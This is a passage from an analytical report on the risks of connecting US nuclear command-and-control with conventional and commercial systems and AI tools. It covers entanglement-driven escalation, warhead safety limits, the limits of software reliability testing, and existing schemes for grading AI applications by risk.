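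The nuclear record partly supports both sides. No US nuclear weapon has ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion, and NORAD learned from its false alarms and separated its test computers from the live ones. But nobody can practise a real nuclear crisis the way a carrier crew lands aircraft every day and quickly learns what works. The "never" half of the always/never requirement also limits how far junior staff can act on their own. High-reliability theory is therefore more convincing about routine nuclear work, such as maintenance, than about how connected systems would behave in a war.

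### Joint All-Domain Command and Control

The Pentagon's main effort to connect its forces is Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), now called Combined JADC2 (CJADC2) because it includes allies. GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025) describes it as a concept for connecting selected US assets on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace so that commanders can share data faster. It is not a single system. GAO (2025) found that after six years, the military services were still pursuing projects largely in isolation and without clear goals.

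Nuclear command has been part of the JADC2 plan from early on. Dumbacher and Stoutland quote General John Hyten, then the second-highest US military officer: "NC3 will operate in elements of JADC2". Integrating NC3 is the fourth of five lines of effort in the Pentagon's 2022 strategy, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026). Admiral Charles Richard, who then ran Strategic Command, told senators that year that nuclear and conventional command could not be completely separated: "We never have, and we will never be able to achieve that" (C4ISRNET, *How JADC2 is improving nuclear command and control*, 2022).

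None of this shows how closely nuclear and conventional systems will be connected, because "integration" could mean that two networks use the same message format, that data flow one way from nuclear sensors to conventional users, or that both missions run on the same equipment. A one-way link lets an army unit see a missile warning without giving its computers a route back into the warning system. If the missions share equipment, a software update for conventional targeting could delay a nuclear message. Faster data sharing also couples the systems more tightly, because a wrong report can reach many commanders before anyone questions it.

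The slow integration that GAO found means fewer connections for now, but services working in isolation will still connect their systems eventually, and they may do it without an overall design. A study reported by Breaking Defense warns that responsibility for buying important parts of NC3 is now split between organisations that do not focus on nuclear surety, the military's term for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control.

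### Satellites and cloud services with other users

Conventional forces already use some of the most important nuclear equipment. The Advanced Extremely High Frequency satellites carry protected communications for both nuclear and conventional forces, and Gebara says the Pentagon completed its move to them from the older Milstar satellites in 2025. The infrared satellites used to detect ICBMs also detect shorter-range missiles with conventional warheads.

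Commercial services add users outside the military. Cortino and Murphy (2026) write in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* that NC3 already relies on some commercial infrastructure, including simple phone lines. They add that the Pentagon is moving nuclear communications towards internet-like networks that may not be proven to work in all the damaged conditions a war could cause. Dumbacher and Stoutland report that the new ground system for missile warning was to use cloud storage, but don't say whether a commercial company would run it. They also report that Strategic Command wanted to use commercial systems but warned that it would be hard to certify them as "fail-proof".

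Commercial services are hard to certify partly because the military does not control them. A cloud company or satellite operator often changes its software to serve all its customers, so a service the military tested in January may be different by March. A company's other customers can also make its network a target. An enemy might attack the network because an army is using it to direct drones, without knowing or caring that it also carries nuclear traffic.

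A big advantage of large commercial-style networks is that they are harder to destroy with missiles. General Chance Saltzman, the head of the Space Force, made this point by asking how many satellites an enemy would have to shoot down if nuclear command and control were spread across 400 of them (quoted in Hays and Mineiro (2024), *Modernizing space-based nuclear command, control, and communications*). The argument is weaker for software failures, which can affect a whole network at once. In July 2025 a software failure in SpaceX's Starlink network, which has thousands of satellites, cut off users around the world for about two and a half hours. The 400 satellites would need different software, or at least separate control centres, to avoid a common-cause failure of this kind. Buying from several makers helps a little. In August 2026 the Space Force gave contracts for its Space Data Network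 to five companies, so a manufacturing defect at one need not affect every satellite (Holmes (2026), *Space Force Awards Space Data Network Contracts to Five Satellite Manufacturers*).

### From a conventional attack to a nuclear crisis

Shared systems can also cause trouble when the cause of a failure is clear. Entanglement means that nuclear and conventional forces share systems, so an attack on one can look like an attack on the other. The physicist James Acton, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has done the most to develop the idea. He worries mainly about what he calls an "incidental attack", in which one country strikes a shared system to weaken its enemy's conventional forces and also damages the enemy's nuclear command.

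In *For Better or for Worse*, Acton (2019) gives four reasons the danger is growing. Conventional and cyber weapons can reach more command systems, the United States relies more on shared ones, cost cutting since the Cold War has left it with fewer backups, and the US, Russian and Chinese militaries all plan to attack such systems in a conventional war.

A war over Taiwan could follow this path:

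1. **China attacks a shared system.** Both sides are using only conventional weapons. US infrared satellites detect Chinese missiles heading for ships and air bases and alert the defences, so China disables some of the satellites.
2. **The United States loses part of its nuclear warning.** The same satellites were watching China's ICBM silos. Ground radars still work, but they would detect an ICBM several minutes later, and there would be no satellite data to confirm what they saw.
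3. **US officers consider why China did it.** China might want its conventional missiles to get through. It might also blind the satellites just before a nuclear strike, and the damage would look the same.
4. **Time runs short.** A president who expects less warning of an attack has less time to decide after one begins. Advisers may recommend acting before China destroys anything else.
5. **The United States responds, and China has to interpret the response.** US commanders might disperse their nuclear bombers as a precaution, or strike the launchers that hit the satellites. Chinese leaders could take either as preparation for a nuclear attack.

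The last step may have become more dangerous. In 2019 Acton thought China was considering a policy of launching its missiles on warning of an attack, before they could be destroyed. Gebara told Congress in 2026 that China was moving toward such a policy. Under it, Chinese leaders would have to decide whether to launch about as quickly as a US president would.

In *Escalation Through Entanglement*, Acton (2018) calls the mistake in the third step "misinterpreted warning" and describes two other mechanisms. In crisis instability, a country fears that it will lose its nuclear weapons unless it uses them soon. In the "damage-limitation window", US leaders fear losing the sensors and communications they would need to destroy enemy nuclear weapons before they are launched. Acton believes an attempt to do this would fail, but that leaders might not realise this or might be reluctant to give up the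 option. He also warns that a country could mistake cyber espionage in its warning system for the start of a destructive attack.

No war has escalated to nuclear use in this way, so the evidence that one could is mostly reasoning about incentives. The war in Ukraine is a partial test. Ukrainian drones struck a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir in May 2024 and bombers at several Russian air bases in June 2025, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. Such strikes therefore do not automatically lead to nuclear escalation. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had little reason to read the strikes as the start of a Ukrainian nuclear attack. It would have much more reason to read a similar strike by the United States that way.

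### The case for sharing

The most direct reply to Acton is *Unraveling Entanglement*, a 2023 study by Snyder and Blanc for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. They consider the fears overstated and the risks manageable. Air Force Global Strike Command, which operates the bombers and ICBMs, commissioned the study and has an interest in that conclusion, but the arguments are good.

Snyder and Blanc point out that the United States had a few communication systems only for nuclear forces during the Cold War, but it had so many short-range nuclear weapons that it relied on ordinary military networks to command them. They found no evidence that officials kept systems separate to avoid accidental escalation. They also doubt that full separation is possible, because radar generally cannot show whether an incoming missile has a nuclear warhead, and a country could hardly prove to its enemies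 that a "nuclear-only" satellite would never help conventional forces. They accept, however, that conventional weapons can now threaten nuclear command systems in ways that were not possible during the Cold War.

Sharing can also make the deterrent more robust. If an attack destroys a military satellite link, a commercial one may still carry the order. Separate systems would add to the cost of maintaining and modernising NC3, for which the Congressional Research Service cites an estimate of $154 billion from 2025 to 2034. A small dedicated network also has few routes and few users, so it may be easier to disable, and its faults may go unnoticed for longer.

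Snyder and Blanc point out that if extra routes make losing one system matter less, an enemy has less reason to hold back from attacking it. And if many shared systems cannot withstand the effects of a nuclear explosion, an enemy losing a conventional war might be tempted to use a nuclear weapon to disable them.

Separating nuclear and conventional systems would change both how often an enemy attacks a nuclear system and what such an attack means. In the hypothetical example below, US officers see a 1 percent chance before the attack that China is about to launch a nuclear strike.

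| | Shared satellite | Nuclear-only satellite |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that China attacks it if it plans no nuclear strike | 50% | 5% |
| Chance that China attacks it if it is about to launch a nuclear strike | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of a nuclear strike, given that China has attacked the satellite | About 2% | About 15% |

An attack on the nuclear-only satellite is much rarer than an attack on the shared one, but much more alarming. Officers who understand this should stay fairly calm about losing the shared satellite, which supports Snyder and Blanc's view that training and planning can manage the risk. But even if officers stay calm, the United States in this example loses the shared satellite's warning in half of all conventional wars. Acton's concern about shared warning satellites therefore seems justified, while a shared link with several good backups should cause less worry.

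### Questions about a connection

An assessor should first list the system's other users, including conventional forces, allies and commercial customers, because each may give an enemy a reason to attack the system or give its operator a reason to change it. The list also needs regular updates, because a system can gain new uses without being changed. Acton notes that if the United States deploys long-range conventional gliding missiles, Russian warning satellites will become useful for detecting them, and so become targets in a conventional war.

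The next step is to find out what else would fail if the system failed. Two radio links that look independent on a diagram may use the same ground station, power supply, cloud provider or software. Shared software can also cause related errors in satellites and radars, and a connection can give an intruder a way in. Switching the system off during an exercise tests this better than studying the diagram, because it may reveal users nobody had listed. Snyder and Blanc recommend working out in advance how command would degrade under attack and telling leaders what to expect, because a president surprised by the losses might escalate too early.

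The assessor also has to ask how each side would interpret the loss. This includes whether US officers could tell an accident from an attack, and a conventional attack from preparation for a nuclear one, in the time available. An exercise can provide some evidence of that. It is much harder to find out whether Chinese or Russian leaders know that a system has a nuclear role, or how they would expect Washington to react to its loss. Acton wrote in 2019 that merely starting serious talks with either country about these risks would be a major breakthrough.

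## Why the risks resist a single number

The United States sets numerical limits on the risk of one kind of nuclear failure, the accidental explosion of a warhead. Engineers can defend those limits because they can test the parts by burning and crushing them. They have no comparable test for most of the digital systems in the deterrent, although they can sometimes still tell which of two systems is riskier.

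### The limits on accidental explosions

The current limits are in the U.S. Department of Energy order *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program*, approved on 5 August 2026. An explosion counts as nuclear if its nuclear yield exceeds the equivalent of four pounds of TNT.

| Situation | Highest acceptable probability of a nuclear explosion |
|---|---|
| Normal conditions, such as storage and transport | 1 in a billion over the weapon's lifetime |
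| An accident, such as a plane crash or a fire | 1 in a million per accident |
| The weapon's chemical explosive goes off at a single point | 1 in a million |

If all 3,700 warheads in the stockpile only just met the first limit, the chance that any of them would explode in normal conditions during its lifetime would be about 1 in 270,000. The first two limits cover accidents such as a short circuit in a crashed bomber. But they apply only until a weapon receives the signals that enable it, so they don't cover a launch that a president orders because of a false warning.

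Carl Walske, a Pentagon official, set essentially the same limits in 1968. Weaver explains in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that agencies had been calculating different things. Some assumed an accident had already happened, while others included the chance of one. It was often unclear whether a probability was for one weapon or all of them, or for a year or a lifetime.

Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, where Weaver works, then found that there had been too few accidents for statistics to show whether a weapon met the limits. Instead, they studied how parts fail, and the results shocked them. Circuit boards melted and made new connections, and wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch. The engineers put the damaged parts in a "burned board room" to show visiting officials.

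The design they developed encloses the critical parts in a barrier that keeps out electrical energy. The only way through is a switch called a stronglink, which opens when it receives one complex pattern of pulses and locks if it receives a wrong one. Inside the barrier is a weaklink, a part the weapon needs to explode. The weaklink fails, for example by melting, at a much lower temperature than the barrier and the stronglink, so a fire disables the weapon before it gets hot enough to break through.

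Engineers can measure those temperatures. They also simulate accidents on computers and check the simulations with physical tests. In one test, Sandia National Laboratories sent a B61-12 bomb down a rocket track into a wall of steel and concrete. The bomb contained its usual explosives but no enriched uranium or plutonium, according to GlobalSpec. Sandia also requires assessments by people whose funding and managers are separate from the designers'.

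### Fault trees and shared causes

No practical number of crash tests could show that a warhead meets a limit of one in a million, so engineers combine larger probabilities that they can support with evidence. They can do this with a fault tree, a diagram that starts with the event to be avoided and works backwards through its possible causes. If any one of several causes is enough to produce the event, the analyst adds their probabilities, which is accurate as long as the probabilities are small. The analyst multiplies the probabilities when all the causes have to occur together, provided the causes are independent.

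Suppose stray electricity can reach a warhead's detonators in a crash only if two stronglinks both fail. Each can fail because of a manufacturing defect or damage from the crash.

| Event | Calculation | Probability per crash |
|---|---|---|
| One stronglink fails | 0.0004 (defect) + 0.0006 (damage) | 1 in 1,000 |
| Both fail, independently | 0.001 × 0.001 | 1 in 1 million |
| Both fail, if 1% of each one's failures have a cause that affects both | 0.00099 × 0.00099 + 0.00001 | About 11 in 1 million |

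With independent stronglinks, the design just meets the limit for accidents. If one in a hundred of each stronglink's failures comes from a common cause, such as a bad batch of metal, the risk is 11 times the limit. To rule this out, the engineers would need to show that common-cause failures are rarer than one in a million. Multiplying the stronglinks' failure probabilities was supposed to make that kind of evidence unnecessary. The engineers can get some of it by using two different stronglinks with different pulse patterns, which the U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* describes as typical. Weaver acknowledges that true independence is harder to achieve in more complex designs.

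The analysis may also be wrong. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the engineers have overlooked something that makes the true probability of an explosion 1 in 1,000 per accident. This possibility alone adds 1 in 100,000 to the overall probability, which is ten times the limit. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, warns that expensive analyses showing accidents to be sufficiently improbable are often wrong. The warhead limits are therefore best understood as demanding design targets, and nobody has confirmed by observation that the warheads meet them.

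A fault tree can be useful without numbers, because drawing it may reveal a shared cause. In *A Hazards Analysis of a Nuclear Explosives Dismantlement*, Bott and Eisenhower used one for a qualitative study of taking a weapon apart. The Department of Energy's order for such work also sets a qualitative standard. It requires two independent measures that would stop each credible sequence of events leading to an accidental explosion, but it sets no limit on how probable the sequence may be.

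### How many tests software needs

An engineer can heat a weaklink until it fails and then show that it has a margin of safety. Software has no such threshold, and a program may handle a million inputs correctly and then fail on one that looks no more demanding. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, identify this lack of continuity as one of the main reasons software is hard to assess. A tester who doesn't look inside the program can only run it many times and count the failures.

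If a program has the same probability p of failing each test, its chance of passing n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly set the upper bound on p at the value that would give a perfect record only a 5 percent chance, which gives 95 percent confidence that the true value is no higher. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n.

| Claim about the probability of failure | Tests needed, with no failures | Time at one test a second |
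|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | About 8 hours |
| Below 1 in 1 million | About 3 million | About 5 weeks |
| Below 1 in 1 billion | About 3 billion | About 95 years |

By the same rule, Sandia's engineers would have needed about 3 million crashes and fires without a nuclear explosion, so they could not rely on accident statistics. Testing software and its users together is much harder. If each exercise in which officers respond to a simulated warning takes an hour, running 30,000 exercises without a break would take nearly three and a half years.

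In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA applied similar reasoning to aircraft control. If software had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, a single copy would have to run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

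Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. If assessors have no prior knowledge of a program's reliability and it runs for 1,000 hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 hours without failing is only 50 percent. To be much more confident, they need other evidence, such as the record of similar programs. But nobody had a good measure of how similar two programs are. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. If identical software with such a fault ran in 450 missile silos, the fault would cause an error in one of them about every 11 years.

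One possible solution is to multiply failure probabilities, as warhead designers do. Three teams write separate programs for the same task, and the system accepts the answer that at least two of them give. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each program fails once in a million runs and runs once a second. The chance that the system fails in an hour is about 1 in 100 million if the failures are independent, but it could be as high as 1 in 100 if they are not.

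Experiments suggest that such failures are not independent. In the best-known one, researchers gave a million inputs to 27 versions of a program and found far more shared errors than they would expect if the failures were independent. Programmers tend to make similar mistakes, and some inputs are difficult for everyone. Separate versions still improve reliability, but testers cannot show that the failure rate is as low as one in a billion without running the combined system for about as long as they would have to run a single program.

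Systems that act rarely but can be tested quickly are an important exception. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system handles one input a day and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, it would need only 1.3 years of testing to meet their aircraft standard. Some nuclear equipment, such as the Minuteman power switch, also acts rarely and has a simple job. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, add that faster computers have made very large numbers of simulated tests practical. The main doubt is then whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that marks the answers is correct. They also say they never set a fixed limit on what testing can show, because that depends on the system and the evidence.

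Mathematical proof can avoid the problem of numbers by showing that a program matches its specification for every possible input. This is strong evidence for a small program with a clear task. But a proof cannot show that the specification was right, and nobody can fully specify what a missile attack will look like.

### What the tests leave out

Even 3 billion successful tests would not show that most nuclear software is safe, because the formula assumes that each test is a random sample of real use, and an attacker chooses the input. Suppose a program fails on one input in 10 billion. Three billion random tests would miss the flaw about three times out of four, while an attacker who knew about it would need only one attempt. The public part of the Department of Energy's order gives probabilities for accidents but not for sabotage. For sabotage, it requires a programme to prevent, detect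 and limit tampering.

Software also changes, and a repair can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much less reliable a bad repair can make a program. They see no way to become confident in a repair except to run the program for a long time without the repair causing a failure. The Air Force plans to update its nuclear planning software continuously, so a version may be replaced before anyone has tested it for long enough.

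Tests may not resemble real use even when nobody is attacking. If one use in 1,000 happens during a crisis and the tests include no crises, a program could pass every test and still fail in every crisis. Developers of a warning system would also have to choose how often to include simulated attacks in its tests.

The risk also depends on how people react to the software, and their reactions change as the software does. Suppose a tool makes a serious error once in 1,000 uses and its operators catch nine errors out of ten, so one error gets through in every 10,000 uses. Engineers then improve the tool so that it errs only once in 5,000 uses, but the operators come to trust it and catch only half of its errors. One error still gets through in every 10,000 uses, although a test of the software alone would show a fivefold improvement.

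Secrecy keeps much of the evidence from people who could check it. Independent statisticians cannot examine recent US false alarms, and US officials know less about Russian false alarms than about their own. Officials with access to the secret records may have better estimates than anyone else, but fewer people can check those estimates for mistakes.

The historical record does not help much either. No accidental nuclear war has happened in the roughly 65 years since missiles went on alert. Treating each year as one test gives an upper bound of 3/65, or nearly 5 percent a year. This rules out a very high risk, but the record is compatible with an annual risk of 1 in 30 or 1 in 30 million. Near misses provide more information, but only if someone can estimate how close each one came to war.

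The harm from a given failure also has no fixed value to put into the risk formula, because it depends on how an adversary interprets events. The Department of Energy's order counts even the perception that a critical component is not working properly as an effect of sabotage.

Dumbacher and Stoutland recommend that digital systems meet "clearly established security and reliability thresholds" before they become part of the deterrent. This is good advice for reliability when engineers can test the system in realistic conditions, as they can with the power switch. A numerical threshold for security would be much harder to justify, because setting it would require predicting what attackers will find.

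### Attempts to quantify accidental nuclear war

Some researchers have tried to estimate the overall risk anyway. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) models how the United States or Russia might mistake a false alarm for an attack and launch missiles in response. It combines fault trees with Poisson processes, which represent random events with a steady average rate. If an event happens λ times a year on average, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−λ), which is close to λ when λ is small.

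The model's main inputs are the probability of a US–Russian crisis, the rate of false alarms, and the probability that leaders would launch in response to one. Data on these inputs are limited. Barrett and colleagues' *Appendix and Supplement* notes that little public information exists on how often either country has held conferences about possible attacks. The counts of US conferences cover 1977 to 1983, and the model assumes that the warning systems and launch procedures have been in use since about 1975. It therefore cannot show whether new software makes false alarms more or less common.

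A much simpler calculation with invented inputs shows how quickly the uncertainty grows.

| Input | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Serious false alarms per year | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Share that happen during a crisis | 1% | 10% |
| Chance that leaders launch after a false alarm in a crisis | 0.1% | 10% |
| Chance of accidental nuclear war per year | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 500 |

None of the ranges looks absurd, but the highest answer is 10,000 times the lowest. The three inputs are unlikely to all be at the same extreme, so a simulation that drew random values from each range would usually give a narrower range of answers. But the average would depend on which values the researchers considered most likely, and they would have almost no basis for judging that for the leaders' decision.

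The model is more useful for comparing policies. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2020) reports that both options its researchers studied reduced the risk of accidental war. One was for the two countries to lower their alert levels part of the time. The institute did not recommend either option, because someone would first need to assess their effects on other risks, including deliberate nuclear war.

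Martin Hellman, a cryptographer, proposed that scientific and engineering organisations estimate how often nuclear deterrence is likely to fail. According to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, his proposal eventually led Congress to require a study, which the National Academies published as *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023).

The committee's task differed from the one Hellman had proposed. It used unclassified information to review the methods' strengths and weaknesses and some of the assumptions behind US security strategy. A second phase examined how those assumptions and methods may affect the strategy, and an abbreviated version of that report is public. Starting with the methods was sensible, because officials might have given a single figure from a prestigious body more weight than the evidence deserved.

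### When a ranking is possible without a number

When two applications share the same unknowns, those unknowns don't affect the comparison. In the invented example above, suppose new software halves the number of serious false alarms and changes nothing else. The annual risk falls from 1 in 5 million to 1 in 10 million under the low estimate, or from 1 in 500 to 1 in 1,000 under the high one. The new software is better whichever estimate is right.

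The condition that the new system "changes nothing else" is hard to meet, though. If leaders trusted the system so much that they became three times as likely to launch after an alarm, the risk would rise by half.

A ranking can also follow from the structure of a fault tree. Suppose one system sends a missile classifier's alerts straight to the command posts, while another sends them only if an analyst checks the original data and agrees. A false alert requires one failure in the first system and two in the second. Two failures together can't be more likely than either one alone, so the second system is no more likely to send a false alert, as long as the classifier performs equally well in both.

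This argument holds even if the failures are not independent, whereas multiplying their probabilities requires independence. At worst, the classifier and the analyst always make the same mistakes, and the use with the analyst is then as bad as the one without. This makes it possible to compare some uses even when a common-cause failure makes their absolute probabilities impossible to calculate.

A very large gap in risk can also justify a ranking. If assessors agree on the range of plausible estimates for each application, and the highest risk estimate for one is below the lowest for another, they can rank the two even when both ranges are wide. NTI's judgement that the backup power switch is less risky than early-warning software probably passes this test, because a switch failure could contribute to a launch only after a long series of other failures.

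Two applications can't be reliably ranked by risk when their estimated ranges overlap and depend on different unknowns. A network defense tool that can cut off a relay station might block a valid order, and the likelihood depends on how unusual wartime traffic is. A tool that forecasts enemy reactions might encourage a disastrous strike, and the likelihood depends on how leaders use it. If one estimate runs from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000 and the other from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000, either application could be the riskier. Scoring each out of five would hide that uncertainty.

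The always/never requirement can also prevent a single ranking. The analyst who checks the classifier's alerts makes false warnings less likely but may delay or reject a true one. Deciding how much of one risk to accept to reduce the other takes more than calculation.

Which use is riskier sometimes depends on the situation. Durkalec and colleagues examined five decisions in an escalating war, from whether to send a nuclear signal to whether to begin an all-out nuclear war. They concluded that the same combination of technologies could encourage nuclear use in some scenarios and restraint in others. For example, software that tracks mobile missile launchers might lead a president to believe it is safe to wait, because US forces could find the launchers again later. In another crisis, the same software might lead the president to believe that a first strike could destroy them all.

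## Existing schemes for sorting applications by risk

Several organisations have tried to sort nuclear uses of software by risk without calculating a probability for each one. NTI's 2020 study started from how advanced the technology is. Later work focuses more on what the software does or how it could cause harm, and some government rules for nuclear facilities and weapons already grade things by consequence. Each scheme can only identify dangers that its factors describe.

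### Sorting by how advanced the technology is

NTI's scheme is a chart with five labels: automated power backups, nuclear planning systems, acquisition systems and problem-solving, cyber defence and situational awareness, and early warning. The horizontal axis, "sophistication of advanced tools", runs from process automation to machine learning. The vertical axis is "potential cybersecurity or AI safety risk". Neither axis has a scale, and the chart is captioned as an illustration.

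The text around the chart explains the two ends of the ranking but not the positions of the planning and acquisition tools. Dumbacher and Stoutland consider backup power relatively low risk because the switch does one straightforward job, and they think machine learning in early warning and cyber defence could introduce additional risks. A high position has no automatic consequence. They ask at what point a new tool needs additional layers of governance and review, but the chart doesn't mark that point.

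As a rough guide, the chart is right at both ends. Sophistication matters because engineers can read and test a fixed rule in a way they can't with a neural network. But it is a poor measure of danger. A "dead hand" could be a single fixed rule to launch if sensors detect nuclear explosions on US soil and the command posts stay silent for ten minutes. As process automation, that rule belongs at the far left of the chart, yet it would be the most dangerous application in the deterrent. NORAD's false alarms of 1979 and 1980 also occurred without machine learning.

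Some advanced tools are fairly harmless. Dumbacher and Stoutland describe a Navy project that used sensor data to predict which parts F/A-18 fighters would need, cutting repair time by 45 percent. A wrong prediction would leave an aircraft waiting for a part.

The study lists that project under acquisition systems and problem-solving, along with a Navy effort to analyse underwater sound with machine learning. The Navy effort could help the United States locate enemy ballistic missile submarines in a crisis, and an enemy who expected to lose its submarines would have a reason to use their missiles early. A single point on a chart cannot represent both the Navy effort and a forecast of spare parts.

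The vertical axis is labeled for hacking and unsafe AI, but severity has no axis of its own. A reader therefore cannot tell whether early warning ranks high because the software is likely to fail or because a failure would be terrible. The distinction matters because frequent failures call for better engineering, while rare failures that could be catastrophic call for an independent check between the software and the president.

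A better scheme would give likelihood and severity separate axes and treat sophistication as one of several factors that can make failure more likely.

### Sorting by the job the software does

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* separates AI uses into two rough tiers. The lower tier includes modelling how warheads age, which stays largely inside the Energy Department and carries less operational risk, although a poorly secured model could leak technical data about the weapons. Early warning and decision support are in the higher tier because they involve urgent judgements with grave consequences.

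The memo proposes stricter oversight where a failure could directly affect escalation or the credibility of the deterrent. It also proposes three kinds of test. Assessors would run a model on data like those it would process in service and measure how often it confidently presents fabricated information as fact. They would observe people using it when those people are tired, distracted or under pressure. They would also attack the system to see how the model and its operators behave.

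The two tiers seem right, but warhead modelling still carries risk. A modelling error that led engineers to approve a weak, ageing component could affect every warhead containing it, and the weakness might stay hidden for years, as with the B61-12's capacitors. The main difference is that engineers have time to take warheads apart and test the components, whereas officers have a few minutes to question a missile warning.

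The memo is less useful for applications that fall between its two tiers. A network guard that can disconnect a relay station does not clearly belong in either tier, nor does a tool that schedules missile maintenance. The first kind of test is also better suited to language models than to a classifier of infrared tracks, for example, which can be wrong without inventing anything.

Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, comes closer to a method that could handle such cases. Saltini argues that the implications of an AI application depend at least on the model's characteristics, where it sits in or next to NC3, and how much human control and redundancy surround it. Saltini also separates rule-based software, basic machine learning and deep learning (the many-layered neural networks behind today's language models) because their risks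 differ. AI appears most beneficial in narrow functions designed with redundancy and oversight.

One advantage of this approach is that the same property can count as a risk in one use and a benefit in another. A model's tendency to invent things is a hazard in early warning, but Saltini suggests it might be useful in war games, where it could confront officers with situations they had not prepared for. The approach also covers systems outside NC3 that feed it information, which a scheme limited to nuclear equipment would miss.

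Saltini's scheme has no rule for combining the three factors. Suppose a deep-learning model merges satellite and radar data, but every command post still receives both original feeds. The type of model and its location suggest high risk, while the redundancy suggests lower risk. Anyone using the scheme has to decide how far good redundancy can make up for a dangerous location. Saltini calls for thresholds for integration but doesn't set them, and recommends that the European Union commission research to identify high-risk applications.

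Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) divide the system in more detail in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, published by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Their three categories are strategic warning, decision support and adaptive targeting (updating the target list as new intelligence arrives). They expect AI to play its main roles in the first two.

Their map shows how quickly a risk grade could go out of date, although it assigns no grades itself. The three functions form a continuous cycle. If the warning system detects a new launch, decision-support software estimates where the missile is going, and the targeting software may then reorder its targets. The same predictive model could serve all three functions, so a model approved for warning would need a new assessment before being reused for targeting, even if its code had not changed.

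Another primer, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025), discusses what counts as "novel" AI in nuclear decision-making. It helps to settle this before writing rules for "AI", because automation has been part of nuclear operations for decades. But novelty is no better a measure of danger than sophistication. No public scheme from 2025 or 2026 seems to grade the applications in the US deterrent individually.

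### Starting from the harm

In a 2023 study published by the research organisation CNA, McDonnell and colleagues begin with the outcomes they want to avoid. One is nuclear mission failure, in which a country tries to use nuclear weapons in war and the attempt fails. This is dangerous because the intended victim would learn that its enemy was willing to launch a nuclear attack, and would have a strong reason to strike before the enemy tried again.

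The other outcome is escalation, in which a conventional war becomes nuclear or a limited nuclear war grows. It can result from an accident, unauthorised use, or a leader's decision. The scheme includes leaders' decisions, which a narrow reading of the always/never requirement would leave out. For example, if a president orders a strike because planning software produced a wrong estimate of China's intentions, the order is valid and the locks on the weapons have worked as designed.

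The study then sorts uses of AI by the direction of their effect. It identifies four areas where AI could reduce risk:

- keeping weapons safe, secure and under control
- helping nuclear forces and networks survive an attack
- giving leaders more time
- calming a crisis or war

In five other areas, the effect depends on the details: maintenance and operations, the performance of nuclear forces, the performance of non-nuclear forces, air and missile defence, and planning and decision support. Planning and decision support is in the higher-risk tier of the Federation of American Scientists' memo. The two schemes conflict less than this suggests, because a use can have an uncertain overall effect and still need strict oversight.

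The list of ways AI could increase risk contains mechanisms, such as excessive trust and the loss of human skills, but no applications. Any of these mechanisms could also undermine an application meant to reduce risk. For example, a biometric lock on a weapons store should make the weapons more secure, but if it malfunctions, it could keep out a crew with a valid order or let in someone without one.

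McDonnell and colleagues also consider how two systems could interact. If one AI system passes launch authority to the most senior person still in contact with the forces, and another sends out launch orders automatically, a malfunction in the first could cause an unauthorised launch with little time to stop it. An assessor who graded each system separately could miss this risk.

Their refusal to label technologies as good or bad comes from a debate in international relations. Scholars tried to explain when wars were likely by asking whether the weapons of the day favoured attack or defence, but they couldn't agree on how to classify the weapons. Barbed wire protects a defender's position, but it also helps an attacker hold captured land, and someone can wrap it around a baseball bat to make a weapon. This is a good argument for grading applications rather than technologies. But a list of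 five uncertain areas gives little help to an official who has to choose which program to examine first.

In *Technological Complexity and Risk Reduction*, Bianco and Paul (2024) examine six technologies together: AI, autonomous systems and drones, anti-satellite weapons, deepfakes, cyber operations and quantum technologies. They want to identify dangers that arise from combinations, such as cyber operations and deepfakes together making it very hard to tell whether a reported threat is real. Some of their technical forecasts are loose. For example, they suggest that quantum computers might run 100 trillion times faster than conventional supercomputers, which could be true only for special problems.

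Bianco and Paul sort risks, rather than applications, into three levels. The first is the technology itself, which may malfunction. The second is how people use it, which includes overreliance. The third is strategic and includes a loss of trust between governments. A problem at one level can cause problems at the next.

The European Leadership Network's *A Guardrails and Self-Assessment (GSA) Framework for Emerging and Disruptive Technologies (EDTs)* (2024) turns this list into measures for governments to take. For malfunctions, its "guardrails" include using the new technologies in NC3 only after thorough testing, keeping backup systems and manual procedures, and publicly committing to introduce only systems that are reliable, transparent and trustworthy. Each guardrail comes with open-ended questions. A government can do all of this without negotiating with anyone, and one that rejects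 the guardrails can still work through the questions in private.

The questions are useful prompts, but they apply equally to a power switch and a warning classifier. They are also easy to answer vaguely, since an official asked how robust the backups are can reply that they are very robust. One question is what criteria or thresholds, such as decision complexity or potential impact, trigger a review of automated decisions. A government would have to write its own grading scheme to answer it properly.

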